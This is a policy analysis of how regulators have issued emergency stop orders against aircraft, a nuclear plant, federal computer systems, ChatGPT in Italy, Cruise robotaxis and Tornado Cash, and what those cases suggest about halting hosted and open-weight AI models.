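The FAA had not practised any of this. The government had standing plans for grounding civil aircraft in a defence emergency, but according to AIN, the last publicly acknowledged field test of them was in autumn 1962. It was also Sliney's first day as national operations manager. Controllers had to work out which airports had long enough runways and enough room to park the planes. They sent 120 flights arriving from overseas to Canada, and the others turned back. The controllers could improvise because they rerouted and diverted aircraft every working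 day, although never so many at once.

Only pilots who still controlled their aircraft could obey the order. Hijackers already controlled United Airlines Flight 93 when Sliney gave it, and the plane crashed in Pennsylvania 21 minutes later, after passengers fought back. Landing the other planes helped against hijackers only indirectly, by making any aircraft still flying easier to notice.

Reopening the airspace took much longer than closing it. On 12 September the Command Center announced a plan with no timetable. According to AIN, flights would resume once enough airports had reported that they had put new security measures in place, starting with the aircraft diverted to Canada and elsewhere. Commercial flights began again on 13 September. The FAA next stopped departures nationwide in January 2023, when one of its own computer systems failed. A former FAA official quoted by Snopes called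 it the first such stoppage since 2001.

### Peach Bottom and the NRC

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the United States. Under section 2.202 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, it can suspend a licence by order, and it can make the order effective immediately if public health or safety requires this or if a violation was deliberate. Any hearing then takes place after the order is in effect. The current rule also allows the operator to ask for an early ruling that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" and should not yet take effect.

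The NRC used this power in 1987 against Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors. On 24 March, its regional office received a tip that control room operators were sleeping on duty, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Investigator Rich Matakas interviewed people over the following weekend, and those interviews established an immediate safety concern, according to an NRC memo. Investigators also confirmed that operators had at times left the control room area unattended (Stello, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, 1988).

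On 31 March, a week after the tip, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director for operations, wrote in the order that the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, "knew or should have known" of the problem and had failed to correct it. The NRC therefore lacked "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, according to the passage quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. Time's *Wake Me If It's a Meltdown* called the order the first of its kind.

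Under that standard, the NRC did not have to prove that an accident was about to happen. A licensed operator has to keep the regulator confident that its plant is safe, and a crew sleeping on duty was enough for the NRC to lose that confidence. This is a much lighter burden than having to show a judge that a particular system is about to cause harm, which probably explains why the NRC could act on the basis of a weekend's interviews.

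Detection was the slowest part. Operators had been sleeping on shift for at least five months before the NRC found out, according to *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*, published in the Los Angeles Times on the day of the order.

The order took effect immediately but gave the company 36 hours to bring Unit 3 to a cold shutdown. Unit 2 was already off for refuelling. Cold shutdown means that the chain reaction has stopped and the cooling water is well below its normal boiling point. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, but the radioactive material left in the fuel keeps giving off heat, roughly 6 percent of full power at first and about half a percent a day later. At a reactor the size of Unit 3, half a percent is more than 15 megawatts. Pumps have to carry that heat away or the fuel can melt. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the running reactors shut down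 automatically when an earthquake struck, but the tsunami knocked out their cooling and three of them melted down.

Shutting down a reactor safely takes hours and requires competent staff. At Peach Bottom, the NRC had to leave that job to the plant's own staff, although it had just declared that it could not rely on them. Aircraft raise a similar problem because a pilot has to find somewhere to land before stopping. An order to stop any system that must be shut down carefully should specify the safe condition the system has to reach and allow enough time to reach it.

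Restarting Peach Bottom took two years. The company changed its management, and the NRC proposed fining it $1.25 million. The NRC also announced fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present or former operators, the first it had ever imposed on individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job*. The company had to work through a larger backlog of repairs than it had expected, and the public could comment on the restart at nine meetings. In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order, but the plant still had to complete a technical checklist before reaching full power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

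The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the restart. As the title of its report, *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed* (via LegiStorm), indicates, the GAO had no major objection to the outcome but wanted criteria for such decisions. Without them, the operator of a closed plant has to guess what will satisfy the regulator, and the public cannot easily tell whether the regulator is being too strict or giving in.

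### CISA's emergency directives

CISA can order a government agency to unplug its computers under section 3553(h) of title 44 of the US Code. The section applies when a known or reasonably suspected threat poses a substantial risk to an agency's information security. CISA may then direct the head of the agency to take "any lawful action" on the operation of the affected system, even if a contractor runs it, and the agency must comply.

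These directives bind only federal civilian agencies. They do not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or any "national security system", and CISA can only urge private companies to follow them. Due process objections hardly arise because the government is ordering its own agencies. CISA could probably use a directive to make a civilian agency disconnect from a hosted AI model, but the developer could still serve everyone else.

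The best-known directive concerned Orion, a SolarWinds program that monitors network traffic. Russian intelligence had hidden a backdoor in Orion's software updates, which agencies then installed. On Sunday 13 December 2020 CISA issued *ED 21-01*, only the fifth emergency directive in its history, according to Defense One (2020). Agencies had to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately, and each department's chief information officer had to attest by noon the next day that the department had complied. CISA wrote that no other known measure would work. The order left agencies without a tool for monitoring their own networks while they were searching those networks for intruders.

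Before disconnecting, agencies with the expertise had to copy the machines' memory or operating systems and search stored network traffic for signs of the intruders. Turning a computer off erases its working memory, including some of the evidence of what an intruder did. Agencies without that expertise had to disconnect immediately, so CISA accepted the loss of some evidence to avoid a delay.

CISA also forbade agencies to reconnect the machines until it said so, and in January 2021 it set out the conditions. Agencies whose networks showed no sign of further activity by the intruders could rebuild Orion with a version that the National Security Agency had checked. Agencies where the intruders had gone further had to keep the machines disconnected until they had consulted CISA. CISA warned that even the checked version might be risky, because the intruders had studied SolarWinds' code and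 might know of other flaws in it.

In June 2021, six months after the order, several agencies had still not finished the clean-up, and CISA was helping some of them remove the intruders, according to GAO findings quoted by House Oversight Democrats (2022). Six agencies said they could not produce enough data to determine what had happened on their networks. Disconnecting a compromised machine is quick, but it does not remove an intruder who has already moved to other machines.

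In January 2024 hackers were exploiting flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, which lets staff log in to an agency's network from outside. CISA first told agencies to apply temporary fixes, but some hackers found ways around them. CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1*, issued on Wednesday 31 January, therefore required agencies to disconnect all Connect Secure products, and a related product, by 11:59 pm on Friday. About 15 agencies were using them, according to Government Executive's *Agencies must disconnect all exposed Ivanti products by Friday, cyber officials say* (2024).

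The same document required agencies to reset each device to its factory state, rebuild it with supported software, and replace its passwords and keys before putting it back into service. Agencies could start as soon as they had disconnected the devices, whereas Philadelphia Electric spent two years satisfying the NRC. A checklist for resetting a device is far easier to write than one for reforming the management of a nuclear plant.

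On 25 September 2025, CISA again ordered agencies to disconnect devices, this time Cisco firewalls, which filter the traffic entering a network. Hackers had altered the permanent memory of some models so that they kept their access after a restart. Under *ED 25-03*, agencies had until the end of the next day to send CISA a copy of the working memory of each device of the main type at risk. If CISA's test found a compromise, the agency had to disconnect the device at once but leave it powered on, again to preserve evidence. Agencies also had to retire models whose support was ending that month, but they could keep a device temporarily if they patched it and reported a critical need for it.

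By April 2026, some Cisco firewalls had malware that could survive both software updates and restarts, a CISA bulletin warned. An updated directive followed, and FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, passed it on to cloud providers. FedRAMP told them to unplug the power supply of each affected device, because a reboot would not remove the malware, but they could plug the devices in again afterwards. An order to turn a computer "off" can therefore mean disconnecting it from the network while it keeps running, restarting it, or cutting its power. The wrong choice may destroy evidence or leave the malware in place.

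CISA more often tells agencies to repair a system than to disconnect it. In February 2026 it gave them two days to update another Cisco product, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026). In October it gave them until that Thursday to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, as Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported.

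### Why operators obeyed

In each of these systems, the law established who could order a stop long before anyone needed to. Pilots, reactor owners and agency heads knew whose instructions they had to follow, and they had to keep dealing with the same regulator afterwards. Philadelphia Electric, for example, needed the NRC's consent to restart its reactors, so it had little to gain by defying the order.

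A regulator can also stop an activity more easily if it knows who must receive the order. The NRC has a short list of licensed plants. Controllers can see most aircraft on radar, but the FAA's list was still incomplete in 2001. According to AIN, estimates of the number of aircraft in the air ranged from 4,300 to 4,873, and the highest figure did not count pilots who were navigating by sight. CISA knows which agencies it can command but doesn't have a full list of their devices, so its 2025 Cisco directive began by telling agencies to find all their affected devices and gave them a week to report a complete inventory. An authority that wanted to halt a particular AI model would likewise need to know which companies were running it, and on which servers.

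The evidence on rehearsal is mixed. The FAA succeeded without a recent drill, but its controllers had practised the separate steps for years. Reactor crews train for shutdowns in simulators and carry one out whenever they refuel. Jennifer Franks of the GAO told Federal News Network that agencies are supposed to test their plans for responding to security incidents. FedRAMP requires cloud providers to keep a special inbox for urgent messages. In an April 2026 notice, it stated that this was "NOT a test" and warned that it would publicly name providers that broke the inbox rules. A developer that has never switched off a large model under pressure may be slow to carry out an order to do so.

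Compliance was easiest to confirm in aviation, because controllers could watch the sky empty on radar. The NRC keeps inspectors at the plants, while CISA relies heavily on agencies' own reports. For instance, after CISA's 2021 directive on flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers, all 23 civilian agencies that the GAO reviewed said they had made the required checks, but Franks noted that this figure was self-reported.

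Such reports can be wrong even when the people making them are honest. In November 2025, seven weeks after the Cisco directive, CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that multiple organisations believed they had installed the necessary updates but had not. The memory copies that agencies had to submit in September were a better check, because CISA could examine them itself.

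## Early suspensions of AI services: ChatGPT in Italy and Cruise in California

In 2023, two regulators stopped AI services that the public was already using, through orders that took effect immediately. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked their access to ChatGPT the next day. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the permits that let Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, run driverless taxis. ChatGPT was available in Italy again within a month, but Cruise never reopened its driverless taxi service to the public.

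### The order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after reading about the bug in the press.

The Garante's concerns soon went beyond the bug. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its later penalty decision, lists them. OpenAI did not properly tell people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

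The order was based on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That article lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The order did not require OpenAI to switch off a model, but ChatGPT can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI could comply at once only by closing the service in Italy. If OpenAI refused, it risked criminal penalties and a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

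The Garante issued the order without first giving OpenAI a hearing. Its president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone, under an internal rule for cases too urgent to wait for a meeting of the four-member board. Such an order lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, within 30 days. The board ratified this one on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

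A post on the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, objected that the order gave no reasons for its extraordinary urgency. The criticism is fair, because OpenAI had already fixed the bug and the other problems had existed since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier. The best case for urgency was that children could still use the service without any age check, but the Garante did not explain why that could not wait a few days for OpenAI's reply.

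### Blocking by territory

ChatGPT still worked in Italy for much of 31 March, the day the Garante announced the order, according to casilli.fr's *ChatGPT banned over data privacy*. That evening OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had stopped offering it there, "though we think we are following all privacy laws", as quoted by iubenda, which sells privacy compliance software. OpenAI also refunded Italian subscribers.

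A company that blocks a country usually relies on IP addresses. Each request arrives with the address of the connection it came from, and commercial databases list which blocks of addresses belong to which country. The server looks up the address and refuses the request if the answer is Italy. This takes a small change to the settings at the entrance to the service, and the model behind it keeps running for everyone else. (Blocking by nationality, as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic required, is much harder, because an address gives no clue to a user's citizenship.)

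A user can get round such a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through a server in another country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with other EU countries and found that Google searches about VPNs jumped on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block. The effect faded over the next three days, presumably because people had found what they needed. *Beyond Code* (2025) also found that searches for "VPN" returned to their earlier level once the block ended.

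Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that the use of Tor bridges in Italy rose by about 9 percent. Tor is a network that hides its users' locations, and bridges are unlisted entrances to it. This is weaker evidence, because a bridge hides the use of Tor from the user's internet provider, which was not blocking anything. It doesn't change what OpenAI sees.

The same study tracked more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy, Austria and France. For two working days, the chance that an Italian developer would publish a new version of a program on a given day fell by half, from about 2.4 percent. The drop appeared among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, but not among the rest, and neither group's total activity changed significantly. *Beyond Code* put the immediate fall in productivity at 8.7 percent. The block clearly inconvenienced some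 people at work, but the study is often cited as finding that Italian developers' output halved, which overstates the result.

Developers also had alternatives, including GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology and stayed available throughout, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). The Garante's order covered ChatGPT but not other companies' products built on OpenAI's models.

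### Return, fine and annulment

OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April, and its managers met the board by video two days later. On 11 April the board set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the order suspended. These included:

- publishing a notice that explained how it used personal data for training;
- giving people in Italy a way to object to this use, and to have false information about them corrected or deleted;
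- no longer citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data;
- asking users their age.

The other two, a plan for stricter age checks and a public information campaign, could follow after the service was back.

On 28 April OpenAI wrote to the Garante that it had met the seven conditions, and it restored the service the same day. Some of the fixes were modest. The age check relied on the date of birth users typed in, and OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false statements, though people could send in requests. None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain the model, so the restored model had still learned from data whose use the Garante considered unlawful. The order worked mainly as leverage, producing changes within four weeks that an ordinary investigation might have taken years to obtain.

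The investigation took years. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. According to ThePrint, OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. The company challenged the fine in court.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. Under the GDPR, a company normally answers in cross-border cases to the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU office. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such an office on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante began the penalty proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The judge, Damiana Colla, held that the Garante should have handed over the entire case, because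 an authority's competence cannot depend on how one classifies the offence.

The 2023 order was not at issue in that case. Colla also noted an exception in Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures for up to three months when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The Garante could therefore still order an emergency stop, but a lasting one against a company based in Ireland would require action by the Irish authority or a decision at EU level.

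### DeepSeek

OpenAI obeyed the Garante while disagreeing with it, but the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek were less cooperative. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked them what data they collected and where they stored it. The next day the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy, had no plans to, and were not subject to the GDPR.

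On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) cites Article 3(2) of the GDPR in response to the jurisdictional argument. That article covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. On the day of the order, the Garante had checked the website and found that registered users in Italy could still log in.

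The Garante has the better legal argument, but it could not enforce its order against DeepSeek. The order was addressed to the company, which controlled access to the service but was in China. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, reported that the website and already installed apps kept working. The Garante had written to an association of smaller internet providers in Italy, but they had no duty to block DeepSeek and it could not require them to. Italian law gives other authorities that power for pirated football and illegal gambling, but no equivalent existed for privacy.

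DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main models. The order did not affect copies that people in Italy ran themselves, because it covered only the companies' own service.

In 2026 DeepSeek reached an agreement with a different Italian regulator, the competition and consumer authority. It promised to add warnings in Italian to its chat interface that the chatbot tends to make things up, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*. DeepSeek would have had little reason to promise this if it had really left the Italian market.

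### The Cruise accident and the missing video

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and braked to a stop. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath, as Cruise later acknowledged. She survived with severe injuries.

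Cruise staff met the DMV the next day and showed it a video. The DMV said that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that the agency learned about the dragging only later, from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording at the meeting.

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm General Motors hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise had meant to show regulators the full 45-second video but that poor internet connections had interfered in some meetings. Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging aloud, preferring to let the "video speak for itself", according to Fortune (2024). Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that some employees knew about the dragging but had not told the colleagues who were to brief the regulators.

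The law firm, whose client was Cruise's owner, found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, but no intentional deception. That conclusion looks generous, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given the national road safety agency a false report on the accident that left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

### The suspension

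On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service, "effective immediately". According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department can suspend a permit when there is "an unreasonable risk to public safety", and a suspension has no set length. The DMV would lift Cruise's suspension only once the company had met the department's requirements.

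The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) cites two grounds for stopping Cruise's public service: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second ground gave the DMV a reason to act even if engineers still disagreed about how likely a similar accident was. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had reasoned similarly when it closed the Peach Bottom plant because it could no longer rely on the operator.

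The DMV had no authority over the driverless cars Cruise ran in Arizona and Texas. Two days after the DMV's suspension, Cruise voluntarily halted its driverless cars nationwide, saying it wanted to rebuild public trust. On 8 November it announced a recall of 950 cars. The cars did not have to be returned, because the remedy was a software update that would keep them stationary after a collision like the one in October.

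Fortune (2024) reported that by January 2024 the Justice Department was investigating Cruise, and General Motors had replaced the subsidiary's management and scaled back its plans. Cruise put some cars back on the road with human safety drivers that year, but General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December.

### Stopping a fleet on public roads

OpenAI could refuse an Italian user's request without putting anyone in danger, but a company can't safely cut the power to a car in moving traffic. It first has to stop accepting bookings. Cars with passengers then finish their trips or pull over somewhere safe to let the passengers out, and empty cars have to get off the street. If the suspension takes effect immediately, even the drive back to the depot is, strictly speaking, driverless operation without a permit, so staff may have to fetch the cars. The DMV made this easier by letting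 Cruise keep its permit to test cars with a safety driver.

A car that stops where it is can also be a hazard. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stalled in a San Francisco neighbourhood and blocked the street, which the company blamed on an overloaded mobile network. To reduce this hazard, engineers program driverless cars to seek a "minimal risk condition", which often means pulling out of traffic. The Cruise car was trying to do this on 2 October when it dragged the woman. The routine for stopping safely caused some of the harm, so a regulator that relies on such a routine needs to know how engineers have tested it.

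### What each order could reach

Suspending Cruise removed the danger its cars posed on California's roads, because a car can only hit people near it. Blocking a chatbot in one country can protect people there from harm caused by their own use of it or by the handling of their data, but not from harm caused by users elsewhere. If a model could help criminals break into an Italian hospital's computers, blocking it in Italy would give the hospital almost no protection, because criminals in other countries could still use it.

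Cruise's compliance was also easier to check than OpenAI's. Anyone in San Francisco could see whether Cruise cars were still driving with no one in the driver's seat, but the Garante could not see from outside what OpenAI was doing with the data it already held.

Both companies acted within about a day of receiving their orders, and most of the delay came before the orders were issued. The Garante acted ten days after the bug and four months after ChatGPT's launch. The DMV acted 22 days after the accident, and for the first 11 days it did not have the full video, which Cruise held. A regulator investigating a hosted AI model would depend on the developer in the same way, because the developer's servers hold the records of what the model did.

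## Tornado Cash: sanctions on software with no operator

Tornado Cash is a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Since 2020 nobody, including its developers, has been able to switch off its core, whereas OpenAI and Cruise could each switch off their own service. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. Its use then fell by roughly three quarters, but the program kept running. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers.

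### How Tornado Cash works

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that records payments in a currency called ether (ETH). Thousands of independent computers keep identical copies of it. Anyone can see every payment and the addresses of its sender and recipient. The addresses aren't names, but connecting an address to a person also connects that person to every payment to or from it.

Ethereum also stores small programs called smart contracts, which run when a user sends them a transaction. Tornado Cash is a set of these. At its core are pools, each of which accepts deposits of one fixed size. Using the 1 ETH pool goes like this:

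1. The user's computer generates a random secret and computes a fingerprint of it, from which nobody can work out the secret.
2. The user sends 1 ETH to the pool with the fingerprint, which the contract adds to its list of deposits.
3. Later, the user sends the contract a zero-knowledge proof. This proves that the user knows the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one.
4. The contract checks the proof, makes sure that nobody has withdrawn that deposit already, and pays 1 ETH to a new address.

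The privacy Tornado Cash provides depends on how many people use it. If 1,000 people have each made a deposit, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing whose money is being withdrawn, but with a single depositor there is no privacy. Many users also pay a relayer, a third party who submits the withdrawal and covers the network's fee. If users paid that fee from their old address, the payment could link that address to the withdrawal.

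The developers could at first alter the pools, but they gave up that ability in 2020 in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024). After that, nobody could change or remove at least twenty of the contracts, including the pools. Other parts, such as the register of relayers, could still be changed.

### What the listing switched off

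The Treasury acted because thieves were using the pools. According to its announcement, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019. The three thefts it names account for about $559 million of that, most of it stolen by the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea. Tornado Cash also had lawful users. Tyler Almeida, who later sued the Treasury, had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers.

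The Treasury said that Tornado Cash had failed to impose effective controls. The developers could have screened visitors to their website, but by 2022 they could not add controls to the pools.

The listing covered the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. It prohibited Americans, and anyone in the United States, from dealing with the listed items. It was not addressed to anyone who could turn off the whole system.

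Many companies between the users and the pools responded by ending or restricting their services. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline. GitHub removed the project's code repository and suspended its developers' accounts. Some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transfers involving the listed addresses, and major wallet apps disabled access or displayed warnings. Ethermine, which then processed Ethereum transactions, stopped handling Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022).

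In September the Treasury explained that Americans could still lawfully work with the published code, as long as they didn't use it to make transactions. GitHub then restored the repository in read-only form. It had removed more than the sanctions required, as companies often do when they have to interpret a broad prohibition under threat of penalties.

The pools kept working. Anyone who could type commands into a terminal could use them without the website. Between 9 August and 1 October 2022, users deposited about 47,000 ETH, then worth $62.6 million, from 487 addresses. The Lazarus Group could still withdraw its money, but Americans needed a Treasury licence to withdraw theirs legally.

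### How far use fell

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, contains the most detailed figures. It compares weekly averages on Ethereum before and after the listing, using data from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
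| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New withdrawing addresses | 439 | 163 | −63% |

Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, report a larger drop of more than 90 percent within a month, on Ethereum and two other blockchains. Their pre-sanctions average of more than 3,800 Ethereum deposits a week looks too high and may be a peak. They count only about 202,000 deposits in total up to June 2025, which rules out a pre-sanctions average above roughly 1,500 a week.

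The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because larger pools give better privacy. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances recovered after an initial rush of withdrawals, and that all but the 100 ETH pool held more on average than before the listing. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools, which had held more than 200,000 ETH, lost over two thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking. But their own counts of deposits and withdrawals imply that about 148,000 ETH was still there in June 2025, which fits Brownworth and colleagues' findings better.

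Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply even though the software was intact, partly because its privacy depends on having many users. When some users left, the rest had less privacy and more reason to leave too. Some of those who left probably moved to other tools, but neither study could track this.

Another weak point was in Ethereum itself. A payment takes effect only once it is in a block, a batch of transactions that the network adds to the ledger. Since late 2022, specialised companies called builders have assembled most blocks, and 12 of them made about 79 percent of the blocks in the New York study. In August 2023 a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions, and several large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Among the large builders, Titan Builder, which made about a tenth of all blocks, then handled nearly all the remaining Tornado Cash transactions.

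Profit doesn't seem to explain why some builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that blocks with these transactions paid 15 to 23 percent less in fees. Its explanation is that some large participants value censorship resistance for its own sake. A government that wanted to block Tornado Cash through builders would have to stop all of them, because one willing builder is enough to keep the pools in use and anyone can become a builder.

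### Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury

Six users, including Almeida and Joseph Van Loon, sued the Treasury. The sanctions rested mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national "has any interest". The users argued that Tornado Cash was not a foreign national or person, that the pools were not property, and that Tornado Cash had no interest in them. The Texas court rejected all three arguments. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision on the property argument alone.

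Judge Don Willett wrote that property, in its ordinary meaning, is something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the pools, because nobody can change, remove or disconnect them. The pools are not property, so the Treasury could not block them.

The Treasury replied that its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". The Texas court had agreed that the pools were contracts, comparing them to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it, and that a contract needs two parties, whereas a user of the pools deals only with code. He also rejected the argument that the pools were services, because services involve human effort and the pools are a tool.

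The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools as an inventor profits from a patent. Willett wrote that a patent, unlike the pools, has an owner, and that any fees came through the changeable register of relayers, not from the pools themselves.

The ruling is persuasive as a reading of the word "property", but it has the awkward consequence that developers can put their software beyond the reach of sanctions by destroying its off switch. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" and left it to Congress to update the law. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity that the Treasury could sanction, and its reasoning does not protect contracts that someone can still change.

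### The delisting and the case against Roman Storm

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, more than two and a half years after adding it. It cited "novel legal and policy issues" raised by sanctions on new technology, quoted in Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025). It kept its sanctions on Roman Semenov, one of the developers, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

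The U.S. Department of the Treasury argued in its *Notice* (2025) to the Texas court that the delisting had made the lawsuit moot. The users still wanted a judgment, as Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* describes, because without one nothing would have stopped the Treasury from listing the program again. In April the judge ruled for the users, declaring the listing unlawful and forbidding the Treasury to enforce it.

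Cristodaro and colleagues mention a partial recovery in their abstract, but their data show no rebound by June 2025. Even so, thieves still use the pools. In November 2026, someone who had stolen $270 million in cryptocurrency began moving tens of millions of it through Tornado Cash (Barrington 2026, *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash*).

Governments also prosecuted the developers. Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev within days of the listing, and US prosecutors charged Semenov and Roman Storm in August 2023. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Prosecutors want to retry him on those two charges. Storm has asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla for an acquittal, and she heard arguments without ruling, according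 to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*.

With that request still pending, Failla postponed the retrial to 26 April 2027, as The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported in August. Storm awaits sentencing on the conviction and faces up to five years in prison. Prosecuting him may deter other programmers from releasing such software, but it cannot stop the pools, because he has no more power over them than anyone else.

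### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight AI model likewise cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Maldonado concludes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that any required safety evaluation of such a model should come before the weights are published. Until then, one company holds the weights, so an order to that company reaches every copy, whereas a day after publication there may be thousands of copies in dozens of countries.

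That is a strong argument, but it depends on finding the danger in time. Users may discover a harmful ability months after evaluators missed it. A ban on publishing may also face a free speech challenge as a prior restraint, and it would not bind a developer in another country. Governments will therefore sometimes want to act against a model that has already been released.

*Van Loon* would probably not prevent the government from treating a copy of an AI model as property. No one controls the ledger that holds Tornado Cash's pools, but every copy of a model is on a disk whose owner can delete the copy or keep others from using it. Under the 1977 act, however, the government would still have to show a foreign interest in the copy, which would be easier for a model from China's DeepSeek than for an American one.

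Large models also need expensive hardware. DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes nine of them, or about $270,000 worth at roughly $30,000 a chip. Most people who want to use the full model therefore go through a company that hosts it or rent the chips from a cloud provider. A government can order those companies to stop and order websites that distribute the weights to take them down.

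The Tornado Cash case suggests that most large companies would quickly comply with an order to halt an AI model, and that some would stop more than the law required. It also suggests that a few would keep running the model, and a host abroad could serve users anywhere. But a host needs more chips for every additional user, whereas one block builder could process all of Tornado Cash's transactions at little cost. The remaining hosts could probably not serve all the users at once. This limited capacity would hamper a fraud that needs millions of model responses a day, but not an attacker who needs a few hundred.

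A cloud provider would also have trouble carrying out the order, because it rents out machines without necessarily knowing what its customers run on them. It could search for files identical to the published weights, but a customer who had retrained the model slightly would have different files. Some users do not need a cloud provider, because they can compress a large model to fit on cheaper machines, with some loss of quality. DeepSeek also published much smaller versions of R1, the smallest of which run on a laptop.

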